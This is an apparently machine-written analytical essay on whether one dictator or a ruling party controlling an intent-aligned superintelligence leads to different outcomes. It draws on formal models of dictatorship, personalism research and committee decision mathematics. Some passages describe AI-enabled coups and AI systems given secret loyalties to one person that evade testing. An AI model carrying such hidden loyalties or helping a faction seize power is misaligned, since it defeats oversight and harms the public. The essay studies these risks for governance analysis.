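# One dictator or a ruling party in control of aligned superintelligence

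## The question and the terms it needs

Aligned superintelligence is hypothetical AI that is far more capable than people at nearly every task and reliably does what its controllers intend. A controller is the person or group whose instructions the AI follows. If an authoritarian state built such a system, voters, courts and newspapers would have little say over how the government used it, so the result would depend on what the controllers wanted. The controller would be one person in some autocracies and a party leadership in others, perhaps a couple of dozen people who decide together and can dismiss their leader.

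How much it matters whether one dictator or a ruling party is in control is a question for AI governance, and also a fairly old question about dictatorship. Some people expect the outcome to depend almost entirely on the ruler's character, while others expect it to depend mostly on institutions. Both groups have to account for the possibility that the technology might turn one kind of autocracy into the other.

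### What alignment leaves open

"Aligned" can mean broadly that an AI acts on good values, or narrowly that it does what its controller intends, whatever that is. The question about dictators and parties concerns the narrow sense.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described a government that uses AI to read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who never voiced the disagreement. An AI aligned to that government's intent would compile the list accurately, while a misaligned one might botch the job or use its access for some purpose nobody gave it. Alignment to intent prevents the misaligned AI's failures but does nothing to stop the government from using AI to identify dissenters.

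The engineering doesn't favour the public either. In the forum discussion *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks), one participant conjectured that making an AI serve one person takes the same skill as making it serve humanity, because in both cases the AI has to interpret people the way they would want. If so, the organisation around an AI project determines whom the AI serves.

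A developer could instead build an AI that refuses certain orders. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a 2026 forum post about artificial superintelligence, considers a system that refuses any command that violates civil liberties. Nobody could later correct this rule, even if the developer had got it wrong. An authoritarian government has little reason to accept this drawback in order to bind itself, and we assume here that it has not done so.

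"What its controllers intend" is also unclear when more than one person is in control. Nine members of a standing committee who disagree have no common intention until they vote or the chairman speaks for them. Joint control therefore needs a rule for turning nine opinions into one instruction, and some assurance that no member can instruct the AI alone. The assurance looks harder to get. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes two ways it could fail: a military might train its AI systems to be loyal to the head of state personally, or someone with access might give them a secret loyalty that testing does not catch. One person could then control the AI even though the state officially has a collective leadership.

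The person with formal authority might not control the superintelligence. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which the head of a US military research programme keeps the first superintelligence and uses it to defeat any soldiers the president sends. One commenter thought this unlikely because such an organisation would probably hand the system over, and noted that Oppenheimer did not use the atomic bomb to take over the country. This objection is reasonable for American research agencies but weaker for states where armed men have seized power before.

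### Personalist dictatorship and collective party rule

A personalist dictatorship is an autocracy in which one leader controls policy, appointments and the security forces, and no institution can check or remove that leader. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) notes in an analysis of Vladimir Putin's Russia that even the leader's own party imposes no constraint. Idi Amin's Uganda in the 1970s is a plainer example. Under collective party rule, a party's leaders decide jointly and can discipline or replace the top leader. Soviet leaders did this in October 1964, when they voted Nikita Khrushchev out and forced him to retire.

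Regimes move between these ends. Mao Zedong dominated the Chinese Communist Party until his death in 1976. His successors shared power more and came to expect the top leader to step down after two terms. The regime has moved back toward one-man rule under Xi Jinping, and in 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit.

Political scientists use the term personalism for the degree to which power in an autocracy lies with the leader rather than with the party or the military. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda measure it with an index from 0 to 1 based on eight observable facts about a regime. Four concern civilian politics: whether the leader appoints people to office for personal loyalty, has founded a new support party since taking power, controls appointments to the party executive, and faces an executive that only rubber-stamps decisions, or no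 executive at all. The other four concern force: whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus, promotes loyal officers or forces others out, has created a personal guard or paramilitary unit, and imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial.

On this index, the average dictatorship became more personalist between 1950 and 2010. Under a single leader, personalism rises fastest in the first years and more slowly after about twenty years. New dictators tend to seek control of the military before they seek control of the party. Many of the highest scores belong to long-serving rulers, but the average leader in the data lasted less than nine years.

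The existence of a party committee shows little by itself, because a politburo that only ratifies the leader's decisions does not limit the leader's power. A strong party can also exist alongside a strong leader. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* used dozens of features of past dictatorships to estimate how they differ, and found three dimensions: party dominance, military rule and personalism. After the purges of the 1930s, the Soviet Communist Party was present in every factory, but nobody in it could remove Stalin. For the question of who would control an AI, Stalin's Soviet Union after the purges belongs with the personalist dictatorships.

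### Why a ruler needs other people

The elite coalition is the set of officers, officials and party figures whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. Its members run the ministries and command the troops, so they could also remove the ruler. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) count palace coups and the breakdown of the support coalition as the internal threats to a dictator, separate from protests and revolutions outside the regime. They use such threats to explain otherwise odd behaviour, such as giving jobs that require competence to people chosen for loyalty. Naming an heir carries a similar risk, called the crown-prince problem, because the successor may gain the means and the motive to take over early.

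Drawing on earlier research, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda say that the threat of a coup is the main deterrent to a leader grabbing more power. Personalism grows when that threat stops being credible, which can happen when elite factions are unable to act together, a failed coup has weakened the plotters, oil money pays for patronage, or a foreign backer supports the leader. An AI that does the coalition's work would also make the threat less credible, possibly to a much greater degree.

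### The vocabulary of character

Claims about a ruler's character usually borrow from personality psychology. The dark triad is a set of three correlated traits, and sadism makes it the dark tetrad. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, define the four roughly as follows:

- Machiavellianism is manipulating and deceiving others for one's own gain, with indifference to morality.
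- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a strong need for admiration.
- Psychopathy is callousness without empathy or guilt, often together with boldness and impulsiveness.
- Sadism is taking pleasure in the suffering of others.

These are matters of degree. Plenty of people flatter a boss or enjoy a rival's embarrassment, but very few would have an old friend killed to secure a promotion.

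Sadism should be considered separately when a ruler has an obedient superintelligence, because a sadist wants the harm itself and so safety and wealth give him no reason to stop. A Machiavellian ruler harms people because it is useful, and may stop when it no longer is.

### Two views of what decides

One view is that the ruler's character decides the outcome. In an ordinary dictatorship, a leader's orders pass through many people, some of whom delay, soften or quietly drop them. With an obedient superintelligence, rulers would no longer need those people and would get what they want, including things no earlier ruler had the means to get. If this view is right, outcomes under one-person control should vary enormously with who rules, even if the regime stays the same. A party leadership should do better than a dictator only to the extent that its members are better people.

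People who hold this view can still disagree about how worried to be. Tom Davidson argued in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, January 2025) that people willing to seize power are more likely than others to have dark triad traits. But he also suggested that such people often behave badly because it pays, and that a world leader with material abundance has less to gain from mistreating anyone. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a forum post about a future under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), similarly suggests that rulers who cannot lose power may be less repressive because they need not fear dissidents. The post also concedes that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control. That is a serious concession, though none of those regimes was secure in the way the argument requires.

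On the institutional view, outcomes depend on who can refuse or replace the ruler and who will tell the ruler the truth. If so, the same person would act quite differently as a dictator than as first among equals in a politburo. A leadership that can outvote or dismiss its worst member should avoid the worst outcomes even if nobody in it is especially kind. It might also reason better. *The value of moral diversity* argues that someone who takes power alone may end up among yes-men who depend entirely on the dictator, whereas powerholders with different values can argue one another toward better ones. But the paper also argues that a small, ideologically uniform group would have much the same problem as a lone ruler. A party that promotes people for orthodoxy is likely to be led by such a group.

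One version of the institutional view holds that it hardly matters whether one person rules or several. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* predicts that power under the CCP would stay with one or a few leaders, and that ordinary welfare would be fairly high in either case. The loss would come from closing off moral progress. The post blames the system of government rather than Chinese culture, citing Taiwan, which shares much of that culture and is far more liberal. On that reasoning, the important distinction is between autocracy and liberal democracy.

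The two main views are easier to reconcile than they appear. CNAS observes that under personalism the leader's personality has an outsized effect on policy and often overrides institutions. If so, institutions determine how much a leader's character matters. It mattered a great deal in Amin's Uganda, and it matters much less where a politburo can vote its leader out. The remaining disagreement is over whether the politburo could still do that once it had the AI.

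### Party rule that becomes one-man rule

Today a dictator depends on supporters to run the state and hold off uprisings, and those supporters can change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI aligned with the dictator's commands performs the key functions of the state, the dictator no longer needs those supporters. *How to make the future better* says that a military and even a whole economy could in principle be aligned to a single person. Party colleagues can discipline a leader partly because the leader needs them, and a general secretary who gained sole command of the AI would need them much less.

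Current systems have not brought autocrats to that point. AI surveillance can identify the disloyal, but people still have to arrest them, and Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. This is good evidence about surveillance but weaker evidence about a superintelligence that commands its own drones, because the drones would replace the enforcers.

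If AI does have this effect, a state could begin with collective rule and end as a personalist dictatorship. The character of the party's leader at the time would then matter after all, and so would how quickly the other leaders noticed what was happening.

### How the question arose

The economist Bryan Caplan posed an early form of the question in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he considered whether a totalitarian order could last. An extract on Econlib (2005) had already identified succession as the key. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand, a figure repeated on Econlib (2008). Writers on AI now call such an outcome lock-in, meaning that one set of values or rulers stays in control for a very long time with almost no chance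 of change.

Caplan worried mainly about how long a regime could last. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, a 2016 blog post on Duck of Minerva, addressed the ruler's supporters, pointing out that leaders who can automate oppression don't need to pay police and militias for it. Althaus and Baumann then considered the ruler's personality, using the example of a Hitler or Stalin with aligned AI.

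Writing on this subject grew quickly in 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that even totalitarian states need humans to staff their security apparatus, and discussed what happens to governments that no longer depend on people. In April, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* examined how a head of state or a small group could use AI to seize power. A forum debate that month, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, compared Chinese and American control of AGI, including what national leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence.

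Much of this work treats one dictator and a ruling party as a single case. Forethought's report is about "a small group—or even just one person". Amodei fears too few "fingers on the button", meaning that one person or a handful could operate a drone army. The difference between one ruler and several may matter little to someone worried about coups in a democracy. Political scientists have studied that difference for decades, from Barbara Geddes's 1999 classification of regimes to later indices of personalism, but the dictators in their data all needed other people to rule.

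### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed a ruler with an aligned superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect. Formal models predict when a leader will share power, given assumptions about what supporters can do to the leader, but AI could make those assumptions false. Personality research on dictators relies on assessment at a distance, which means judging someone from records, biographies or informants without examining the person. Its results may be partly circular, since a biographer who knows about a dictator's massacres will look for signs of cruelty in his childhood and find them. Experiments and surveys avoid that problem, but they study ordinary people with little or no power.

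Records of succession show how autocracies have replaced leaders who died or lost power. Statistical comparisons of leaders and regimes cover many countries, but countries do not get their rulers at random, and a crisis that brings a brutal leader to power can also cause the brutality of the years that follow. Histories of communist parties cover few cases, but they show most closely how colleagues tried to stop a leader or decided not to try. Analyses of political power under AI address the technology directly, but no past case exists to test them against, so their conclusions depend on how well they explain why rulers have needed supporters.

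## Formal models of why dictators share power

A formal model of dictatorship is a mathematical game with a few players, such as a ruler, some allies and a challenger. The modeller specifies what each player wants and can do, then works out how they would act if each looked after their own interests. Dictators in these games usually have ordinary motives, such as political survival, ideology and money. In their review of the field, *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) list these three and say that democratic politicians want the same things but face more constraints.

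These models can show how a ruler's behaviour changes with his dependence on others. They can't show whether character matters more, because they give every ruler much the same character. They are more useful for working out exactly what a ruler needs other people for.

### The price of a supporter

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory describes any political system with two numbers. The selectorate, S, is the number of people who could become the leader's supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the number of them whose support the leader needs, which in an autocracy means roughly the elite coalition. W is about half of S in a democracy and a tiny fraction of S in a personalist dictatorship.

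Gehlbach and colleagues work through a simple version. A leader has revenue R and pays each of W supporters the same amount. A challenger must win over at least one of them, and can promise each member of a new coalition up to R/W. But once in power, the challenger will keep the W people he likes best from the S who are eligible, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be. A defector therefore has only a W/S chance of staying in the coalition, so the promise is worth R/W × W/S = R/S. The leader can match it by paying each supporter R/S, and keeps R(1 − W/S) for himself.

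Suppose the revenue is $100 million, the selectorate has 10,000 people and the winning coalition has 100. The challenger can promise each supporter $1 million, but a supporter has only a 1% chance of collecting, so the promise is worth $10,000. The leader can match that for all 100 supporters with $1 million and keep $99 million. Supporters stick with a leader who gives them little because they would probably lose their place under anyone else, which selectorate theorists call a loyalty norm. If the selectorate shrinks to 200 people while the coalition stays at 100, a defector has a 50% chance of a place in the new coalition. The leader must then pay each supporter $500,000 and keeps only half the revenue.

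Party rule therefore does not always force a leader to give colleagues a lot in return for their support. The leader has to if few people could replace them, but not if the party has thousands of ambitious members who could.

In the full theory, the leader can also spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone. Giving cash to each supporter costs more as their number grows, whereas a public good costs the same however many people enjoy it. If $50 million is divided among 100 supporters, each gets $500,000, which is worth more to them than any hospital programme. If it is divided among 50,000, each gets $1,000, and they may well prefer hospitals. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* therefore predicts that leaders with small coalitions will concentrate on private rewards and that leaders with large ones will work harder at effective policy. A committee of twenty is still a very small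 coalition, so by this reasoning, moving from one ruler to twenty does little for the public unless each of the twenty depends on many more people.

Selectorate theory takes W and S as given. W is above zero because a leader needs human labour and arms, including people to command the troops and collect the taxes. If W fell to zero, the dictator in the example would gain only $1 million, because that is all he was paying his 100 supporters. The leader with the selectorate of 200 would gain $50 million. Either leader could still build hospitals if he wanted to, but he would not need to build them to stay in power.

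Ordinary people matter in later versions of the theory because they can revolt. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, a leader who fears revolution can restrict assembly and information so that opponents can't organise, or can buy them off with more public goods. The better choice depends partly on the source of government revenue. Keeping people from communicating also makes them less productive, which reduces revenue much more for a ruler who taxes their work than for one who sells oil. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) estimated the risks of revolution and coup that leaders faced, and argued that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and concentrate power when elites are.

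### How allies deter a power grab

No court will enforce a dictator's agreement to share power, which is why Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), treats the threat of removal as the only effective deterrent. The threat is real enough. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by nonconstitutional means, a category that leaves out natural deaths, elections and hereditary successions. He could establish what happened to 303 of them:

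| How the leader lost office | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 |
| Popular uprising | 32 |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 |
| Assassination | 20 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 |

Insiders account for 68% of these exits. Svolik calls all of these removals coups, but he uses the term for removal by any insider, including civilians, so it covers Khrushchev's fall. The figures don't show how often fear of a coup restrained a dictator, because there was no coup to count when it did. They also leave out rulers who died of natural causes in office, some of whom had made themselves too strong to remove.

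Svolik distinguishes contested autocracy, in which allies can still credibly threaten the dictator, from established autocracy, in which they no longer can. A dictator who starts as first among equals can become an established autocrat through a series of small power grabs. Each time, the allies are unsure what he has done and whether a rebellion would succeed, so they may let it pass. After several successful grabs, they are too weak to stop the next one. Svolik expects this to happen rarely, because the allies usually react at some point. Established autocrats tend to lose power for reasons unrelated to their allies. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

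In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik (2009) model a ruler who personally controls some share of all political power, while local notables control the rest. A government needs more than a certain threshold of power to survive. Suppose the threshold is 55%. A ruler with 30% needs allies who hold more than 25%, and the notables could govern without him because together they hold 70%. A ruler with 60% needs no allies. Boix and Svolik analyse only cases in which the notables could form a government of their own. But as a ruler's share grows, the notables lose the ability to replace him before he stops needing their support. A ruler with 50%, for example, still needs allies, but the notables together hold only 50%, which is too little to govern without him.

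Even when a rebellion could work, the allies have to pull it off together. Each ally in the model gets a slightly different impression of what a challenger would give them, and joins if it looks good enough. Anyone who joins a rebellion that fails suffers a punishment, and anyone who stays loyal while it succeeds gets nothing. If the differences between impressions are small, an ally joins when the challenger's offer exceeds

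*share of allies needed for success × (reward from the ruler + punishment for failure).*

Suppose a rebellion needs half the ruler's allies to succeed, the ruler pays each ally 4, and a failed rebel loses 6 in punishment. The challenger must then offer each ally more than 5, or more than 3 if the ruler stops paying. A challenger who offers 4 will therefore bring down the ruler only if the ruler breaks his promise to pay. If the ruler raises the punishment to 16, the challenger must offer more than 8 even when the ruler pays nothing, so the ruler can safely break his promises. In today's dictatorships, the ruler needs people to inflict the punishment, and they may have to arrest their own friends.

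Rulers and allies both gain from a committee that meets regularly. Boix and Svolik assume that in bad years there is nothing to share. Allies who receive nothing can't easily tell a bad year from a dishonest ruler, so they might overthrow someone who has kept his word. Regular meetings and fixed rules let allies see more of the government's affairs and make it easier to spot a ruler who breaks the agreement. In Svolik's account, this is the main function of parties and politburos. Magaloni's *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) adds that the party must actually control who gets which post and that its members must expect the party to last, because otherwise a promise of promotion in ten years is worth very little to them.

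Detecting a violation helps allies only if they can punish it. Svolik concludes that institutions fail without a credible threat of force behind them, and he argues that this is why collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao but not Mao or Deng Xiaoping. Meng's *Accessing the State* uses a different model and reaches a compatible conclusion, that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state and therefore the means to become challengers. Running the defence ministry might give someone those means, but sitting on a committee that only hears reports would not.

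Boix and Svolik found some statistical support for their prediction that legislatures would disappear when power shifted toward the ruler. They used export concentration and the end of the Cold War as stand-ins for such shifts. These are loose stand-ins, because a country that depends on one export differs from others in many ways besides its ruler's strength. They also found that leaders with such institutions stayed in power longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns.

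The crucial assumption is that most dictators control too few resources to govern alone. In practice, an ally's share of power consists mostly of people who would follow that ally's orders, such as soldiers, police and provincial officials. Svolik mentions that Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept his army small and badly equipped to limit its leverage over him.

### Why anyone helps a dictator to power

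Myerson (2008), *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader who has not yet won power and needs people to fight for him. They will want a reward afterwards, but they have reason to doubt they will get it, because by then he may no longer need them. The leader solves this problem by giving his supporters the power to bring him down.

In Myerson's model, the ruler of an island collects a steady revenue and needs captains to fight challengers, who arrive at random. In his numerical example, the revenue is 90 a year (taking his unit of time as a year), a challenger comes every five years on average, each battle costs a captain 5, and everyone discounts future income at 5% a year. In equilibrium, each side has 30 captains, so each wins half its battles. A captain then needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, so the ruler pays his captains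 75 a year in total and keeps 15.

The present value of the ruler's income under this arrangement is 100. If he stopped paying everyone and kept the income until the next challenger defeated him, it would be 360. The captains can work this out, so they won't fight for him unless cheating them would bring punishment before the next challenger arrives.

The captains' power over the leader depends on how they are organised. Under an absolute ruler, each captain deals with the leader separately and doesn't know how he treats the others. In a weak court the captains talk to one another, and if he cheats one of them, they all refuse to fight in the next battle. He would still gain the 360 by cheating. In a strong court they depose him at once if he cheats, so he gains nothing. In the example, an absolute ruler can't raise any army against rivals with more than about 12 captains. The limit is about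 16 with a weak court and 38 with a strong one. Leaders who compete for power therefore do better if their supporters can remove them.

This argument favors checks on a single ruler, but it offers less support for a committee of equals. Myerson also considers an oligarchy in which the captains share all the revenue equally. Every new member takes a full share, so the oligarchs prefer a small group. They have 18 captains when their rivals are similar oligarchies, compared with 30 for leaders with strong courts. The gap widens as challenges become rarer, and with these numbers, if challengers came less than once every twenty years, the oligarchs would have no reason to maintain any fighting force. A ruling party with no serious enemies might likewise narrow its inner circle without anyone seizing power.

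In Myerson's model, the court works by coordinating expectations. The captains abandon a leader who cheats because each expects the others to. Boix and Svolik doubt this, because they think people who risk execution will look instead at who has the troops. Their objection seems right for a ruler with a large force of his own, though even then each ally has to guess what the others will do.

*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* has a smaller version of Myerson's game that shows when a leader stops needing a court. Two notables can help the leader in each of two rounds. He survives if both help and falls if neither does. Suppose helping costs a notable 3 each time, and the regime's survival is worth 4 to each notable and 5 to the leader. Two rounds of help cost each notable 6, so the leader has to pay each of them 2 after the first round to make helping worthwhile.

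Everything then turns on how likely he is to survive with only one helper:

- Below 60%, he pays both, because he can't afford to lose either.
- Between 60% and 75%, he would rather cheat one of them. At 70%, for example, cheating gives him an expected 1.5, whereas honesty gives him 1. A council where the notables can compare payments prevents this, because both would stop helping.
- Above 75%, each notable gains by helping in the second round whatever the other does, so they can no longer credibly threaten to quit together.

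A leader in the top range has little to fear from a council of this kind. He enters that range when he can nearly rule with only one helper, well before he can rule alone.

Myerson's argument depends on rulers facing repeated challengers and needing the voluntary effort of captains to defeat them. He treats the tyrannies of Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, who terrorised their own courts, as exceptions in which early supporters failed to foresee what their leader would become. That is reasonable in a general theory, but one such failure would be enough to leave a ruler unchecked if that ruler never needed captains again. The only protection would be for supporters to foresee the danger and refuse to help beforehand.

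### When rivals stay together

The models so far treat the ruler as a special player. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) drops that assumption. In its model, each member of a group holds some amount of power and gets a share of the benefits of rule in proportion to it. Any subgroup with more power than everyone else combined can expel the others, and nobody can credibly promise not to expel more people later.

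In a simple example, a ruling group has three members, A, B and C, with power 3, 4 and 5. Nobody can rule alone, because any two outweigh the third. A and B could expel C, 7 to 5, but A refuses because A foresees that B could then expel A, 4 to 3. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three stay, even though they have no constitution and may well dislike one another.

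If C's power rises to 10, C outweighs A and B combined, expels both and rules alone.

In general, a coalition is stable if it doesn't contain a smaller stable coalition with more than half of its total power. A single person always counts as a stable coalition, so a coalition of two people with unequal power is never stable, because the stronger one can expel the weaker. Anyone with more power than all the others combined can rule alone.

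The strongest member can be expelled. Gehlbach and colleagues add a member D, with power 10, to the original three. A, B and C have 12 between them and are stable as a trio, so they can safely expel D. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare this to the Soviet leadership after Stalin's death, when the other leaders got rid of Lavrentiy Beria, the powerful head of the security police. If Stalin is added with power 20, all five stay together because no smaller stable group has more than half of the total power. By the same rule, with 23 he would outweigh the other four combined and need none of them.

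In the three-person case, C's power could grow from 5 to 6.9 without changing the coalition's membership, although C's share of the benefits would increase. Collective rule ends once C's power passes 7. The members might see very little warning of this in the committee's behavior.

The model holds power fixed. If power could shift, A and B might have only a limited time in which they could expel C. B would gain from acting early but would need A's help, and A would gain nothing by helping, because B would then expel A, just as C would if A waited. To win A's help, B would have to offer some guarantee against this, which the model rules out. Real politicians sometimes find such guarantees, for instance by agreeing that no one will hold both the party post and the government post.

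The example also depends on the assumptions that everyone knows exactly how much power each member has and that the stronger side always wins. Nobody can measure a politburo member's power that precisely, so the example is better evidence about how such coalitions hold together than about when a particular one will break up. As in Boix and Svolik's model, a member's power will usually consist of armed men and loyal officials. Anything that lets one member command force without them directly changes the members' relative power.

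### Loyal or competent subordinates

Even a dictator with no rivals of equal rank has to appoint officials. Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) models a ruler who needs a chief minister but worries that the minister will join a plot. A competent minister is better at judging the state of the country, which also makes him better at judging which plots will succeed.

Suppose half of all plotters are strong and succeed 90% of the time if the minister joins them, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. Joining a successful plot gains the minister 10, and joining a failed one loses him 20. An incompetent minister can't tell strong plotters from weak ones. If he joined, he would have an even chance of success and an expected loss of 5, so he stays loyal. A competent minister recognises a strong plotter, expects to gain 7, and betrays the ruler. Because he stays loyal only when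 the plot would probably fail anyway, a vulnerable dictator may prefer an incompetent minister.

Alexei Zakharov's 2016 model explains the same trade-off differently. A capable official can expect to find a good job under the next ruler, whereas a mediocre one depends on the present ruler and will work harder to keep him in power. Under either explanation, the dictator is safer but gets worse advice and worse administration.

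In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026), Egorov and Sonin describe an autocracy that degenerates as it represses more. Repression makes the ruler safer for a while, but it also means he would lose more if he fell from power, perhaps his life. He then cares even more about loyalty and less about competence, and makes decisions with poorer information. This plausibly explains how an experienced ruler could make an enormous mistake that many people in his own government might have warned him about, though a single war can't show that the explanation is right.

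All of these models of appointments assume that capable advisers have their own ambitions, as capable people tend to. A ruler whose most capable adviser was an obedient AI could have both competence and loyalty, and would lose one of the few practical reasons to tolerate talented colleagues.

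## One ruler's values compared with a committee's: what the mathematics shows

The formal models above assume that all rulers have much the same character, and vary the institutions around them. We can also keep the institutions simple and vary the character. Suppose the values of each person in control are drawn at random, so nobody knows beforehand whether that person will be kind, indifferent or cruel. There is one draw for a dictatorship and seven for a committee of seven.

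Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, uses an investment analogy to explain why centralising power makes outcomes more variable. A country could give all its wealth to one manager picked at random, or a tenth each to ten managers who work independently. The expected return is the same, but it is more volatile with one manager, because nobody else's results can offset a bad performance. Similarly, a highly centralised state might end up with Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore or Idi Amin of Uganda. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth rates vary more among less democratic countries.

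One reply is that a country with a single ruler can choose that person more carefully. Sah doubts that this helps much, because candidates learn to pass whatever test is used, and nobody can foresee which qualities the future will require. In any case, few dictators came to power through a careful search for the best candidate.

### How much averaging narrows the spread

We can give each possible leader a score for how good their values are. The variance of these scores, s², measures how much leaders differ. The correlation between two leaders' scores, r, is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they always match. We assume for now that the committee's policy reflects the average of its n members' scores.

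The variance of a sum is the sum of all the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of members. There are n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each. Taking the average divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n²:

*variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)*

For seven members, this comes to:

- 0.14s² if r = 0
- 0.57s² if r = 0.5
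- 0.91s² if r = 0.9

A committee whose members' values have a correlation of 0.9 is therefore almost as unpredictable as a single ruler. Adding members doesn't help much, because the variance never falls below rs². At r = 0.5, going from seven members to twenty-five only reduces it from 0.57s² to 0.52s².

Statisticians have the same problem when they average the predictions of many similar models. *Random Forests*, a textbook chapter by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, describes a method that deals with it by making the models less alike. Promoting people for orthodoxy makes a party's leaders more alike, which makes the problem worse.

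### What each decision rule does with an extreme member

Committees rarely average their members' wishes, and how they decide can matter more than their size. Suppose, for illustration, that each person independently has a 10% chance of being a sadist. A single ruler would then be a sadist 10% of the time. A seven-member committee would have a majority of sadists only 0.3% of the time, but it would have at least one 52% of the time (1 − 0.9⁷).

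If the majority rules, the risk is 0.3%. If one member eventually takes over, the risk is 10% when sadists are no better than others at seizing power, and 52% when a sadist always wins if the committee has one. A committee that is likely to be taken over by its most ruthless member could therefore be more dangerous than a ruler picked at random.

Suppose seven leaders must decide how many political prisoners to hold. Six want 1,000 and the seventh wants a million. Averaging their wishes gives about 144,000, so one fanatic raises the number far above what the other six want. If he exaggerated and demanded seven million while the others answered honestly, the average would be about the million he wanted.

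Under majority rule, the seventh member has no such influence. According to the median voter theorem, when the options lie along a single line, the one the middle member prefers can beat any other. Here that option is 1,000 prisoners, and it would still be 1,000 if the seventh member wanted a billion. If scores follow a bell curve, the median of seven independent members has a variance of about 0.21s², which is higher than the average's 0.14s², but the median is far less sensitive to one extreme member.

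Giving every member a veto makes a new policy of cruelty even less likely, but it also protects any policy already in place. All seven members would have to be sadists to agree on cruelty for its own sake, and the chance of that is one in ten million. But if the camps are already open and closing them requires unanimity, there is a 52% chance that the committee has a sadist who could keep them open. The same would be true of a standing order to an AI if revoking it required unanimity.

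Vote-trading can undo much of the protection that majority rule offers. Suppose each of the seven members has a pet project that would benefit him by 10 and harm each of the others by 3. The committee would reject every project six to one if it voted on each separately. But four members can agree to support one another's projects. Each of them then gains 10 from his own project and loses 9 from the other three, a net gain of 1, while each member outside the deal loses 12. A sadist needs only three colleagues who want their own projects enough to accept his. His vote is as useful to them as anyone else's, and none of them has to consider the harm to people outside the committee.

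The members could also divide the country's resources, or its people, and each do as he likes with a seventh. Any sadist on the committee would then get a share. The chance that somebody lives under a sadist rises from 10% with a single ruler to 52% with the committee, but each sadist controls only a seventh of the population. The expected proportion of people living under a sadist is 10% in both cases.

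### Mistakes by people who want the same thing

Leaders with decent aims can still give an obedient AI a disastrous order. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) study committees whose members share the same goals and differ only in judgement. A project goes ahead if at least k of the n members approve it. A higher k stops more bad projects, but also more good ones.

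Suppose each member approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and the members' errors are independent:

| Who must approve | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 70% | 30% |
| Any one of seven | over 99.9% | 92% |
| Four of seven | 87% | 13% |
| All seven | 8% | 0.02% |

Majority rule does better than a single ruler on both counts. Whether the committee should be stricter depends on how much harm a bad project does. Sah gives a general formula for the best k. In this example, each approval multiplies the odds that a project is good by 70/30, or 2.33, and each refusal divides them by the same amount. If half of all projects are good, six approvals and one refusal leave odds of about 69 to 1 in the project's favour. The committee should therefore require unanimity only if a bad project does more than 69 times as much harm as a good one does good.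 Unanimity would be far too strict for building a factory, but it might be reasonable for an irreversible order to a superintelligence.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, where any one decision-maker can approve it. Hierarchies reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible. This seems sensible for an economy, where a failed project usually costs no more than the investment. But a leadership in which every member can instruct the AI without the others' approval is also a polyarchy, and it would accept 92% of bad projects in the example above.

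These results depend on members making different mistakes. If all seven rely on the same briefing, they may well all be wrong together.

### When a narrower spread is better

If the value of the future rises in proportion to the controllers' average score, the variance of that score doesn't matter, so one ruler and seven who average their wishes have the same expected result. *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1991) makes the general point with a two-manager example, in which centralisation leaves the average number of good managers unchanged but makes the number more variable. The added variability reduces expected output if each additional good manager adds less than the one before, and increases it if each adds more.

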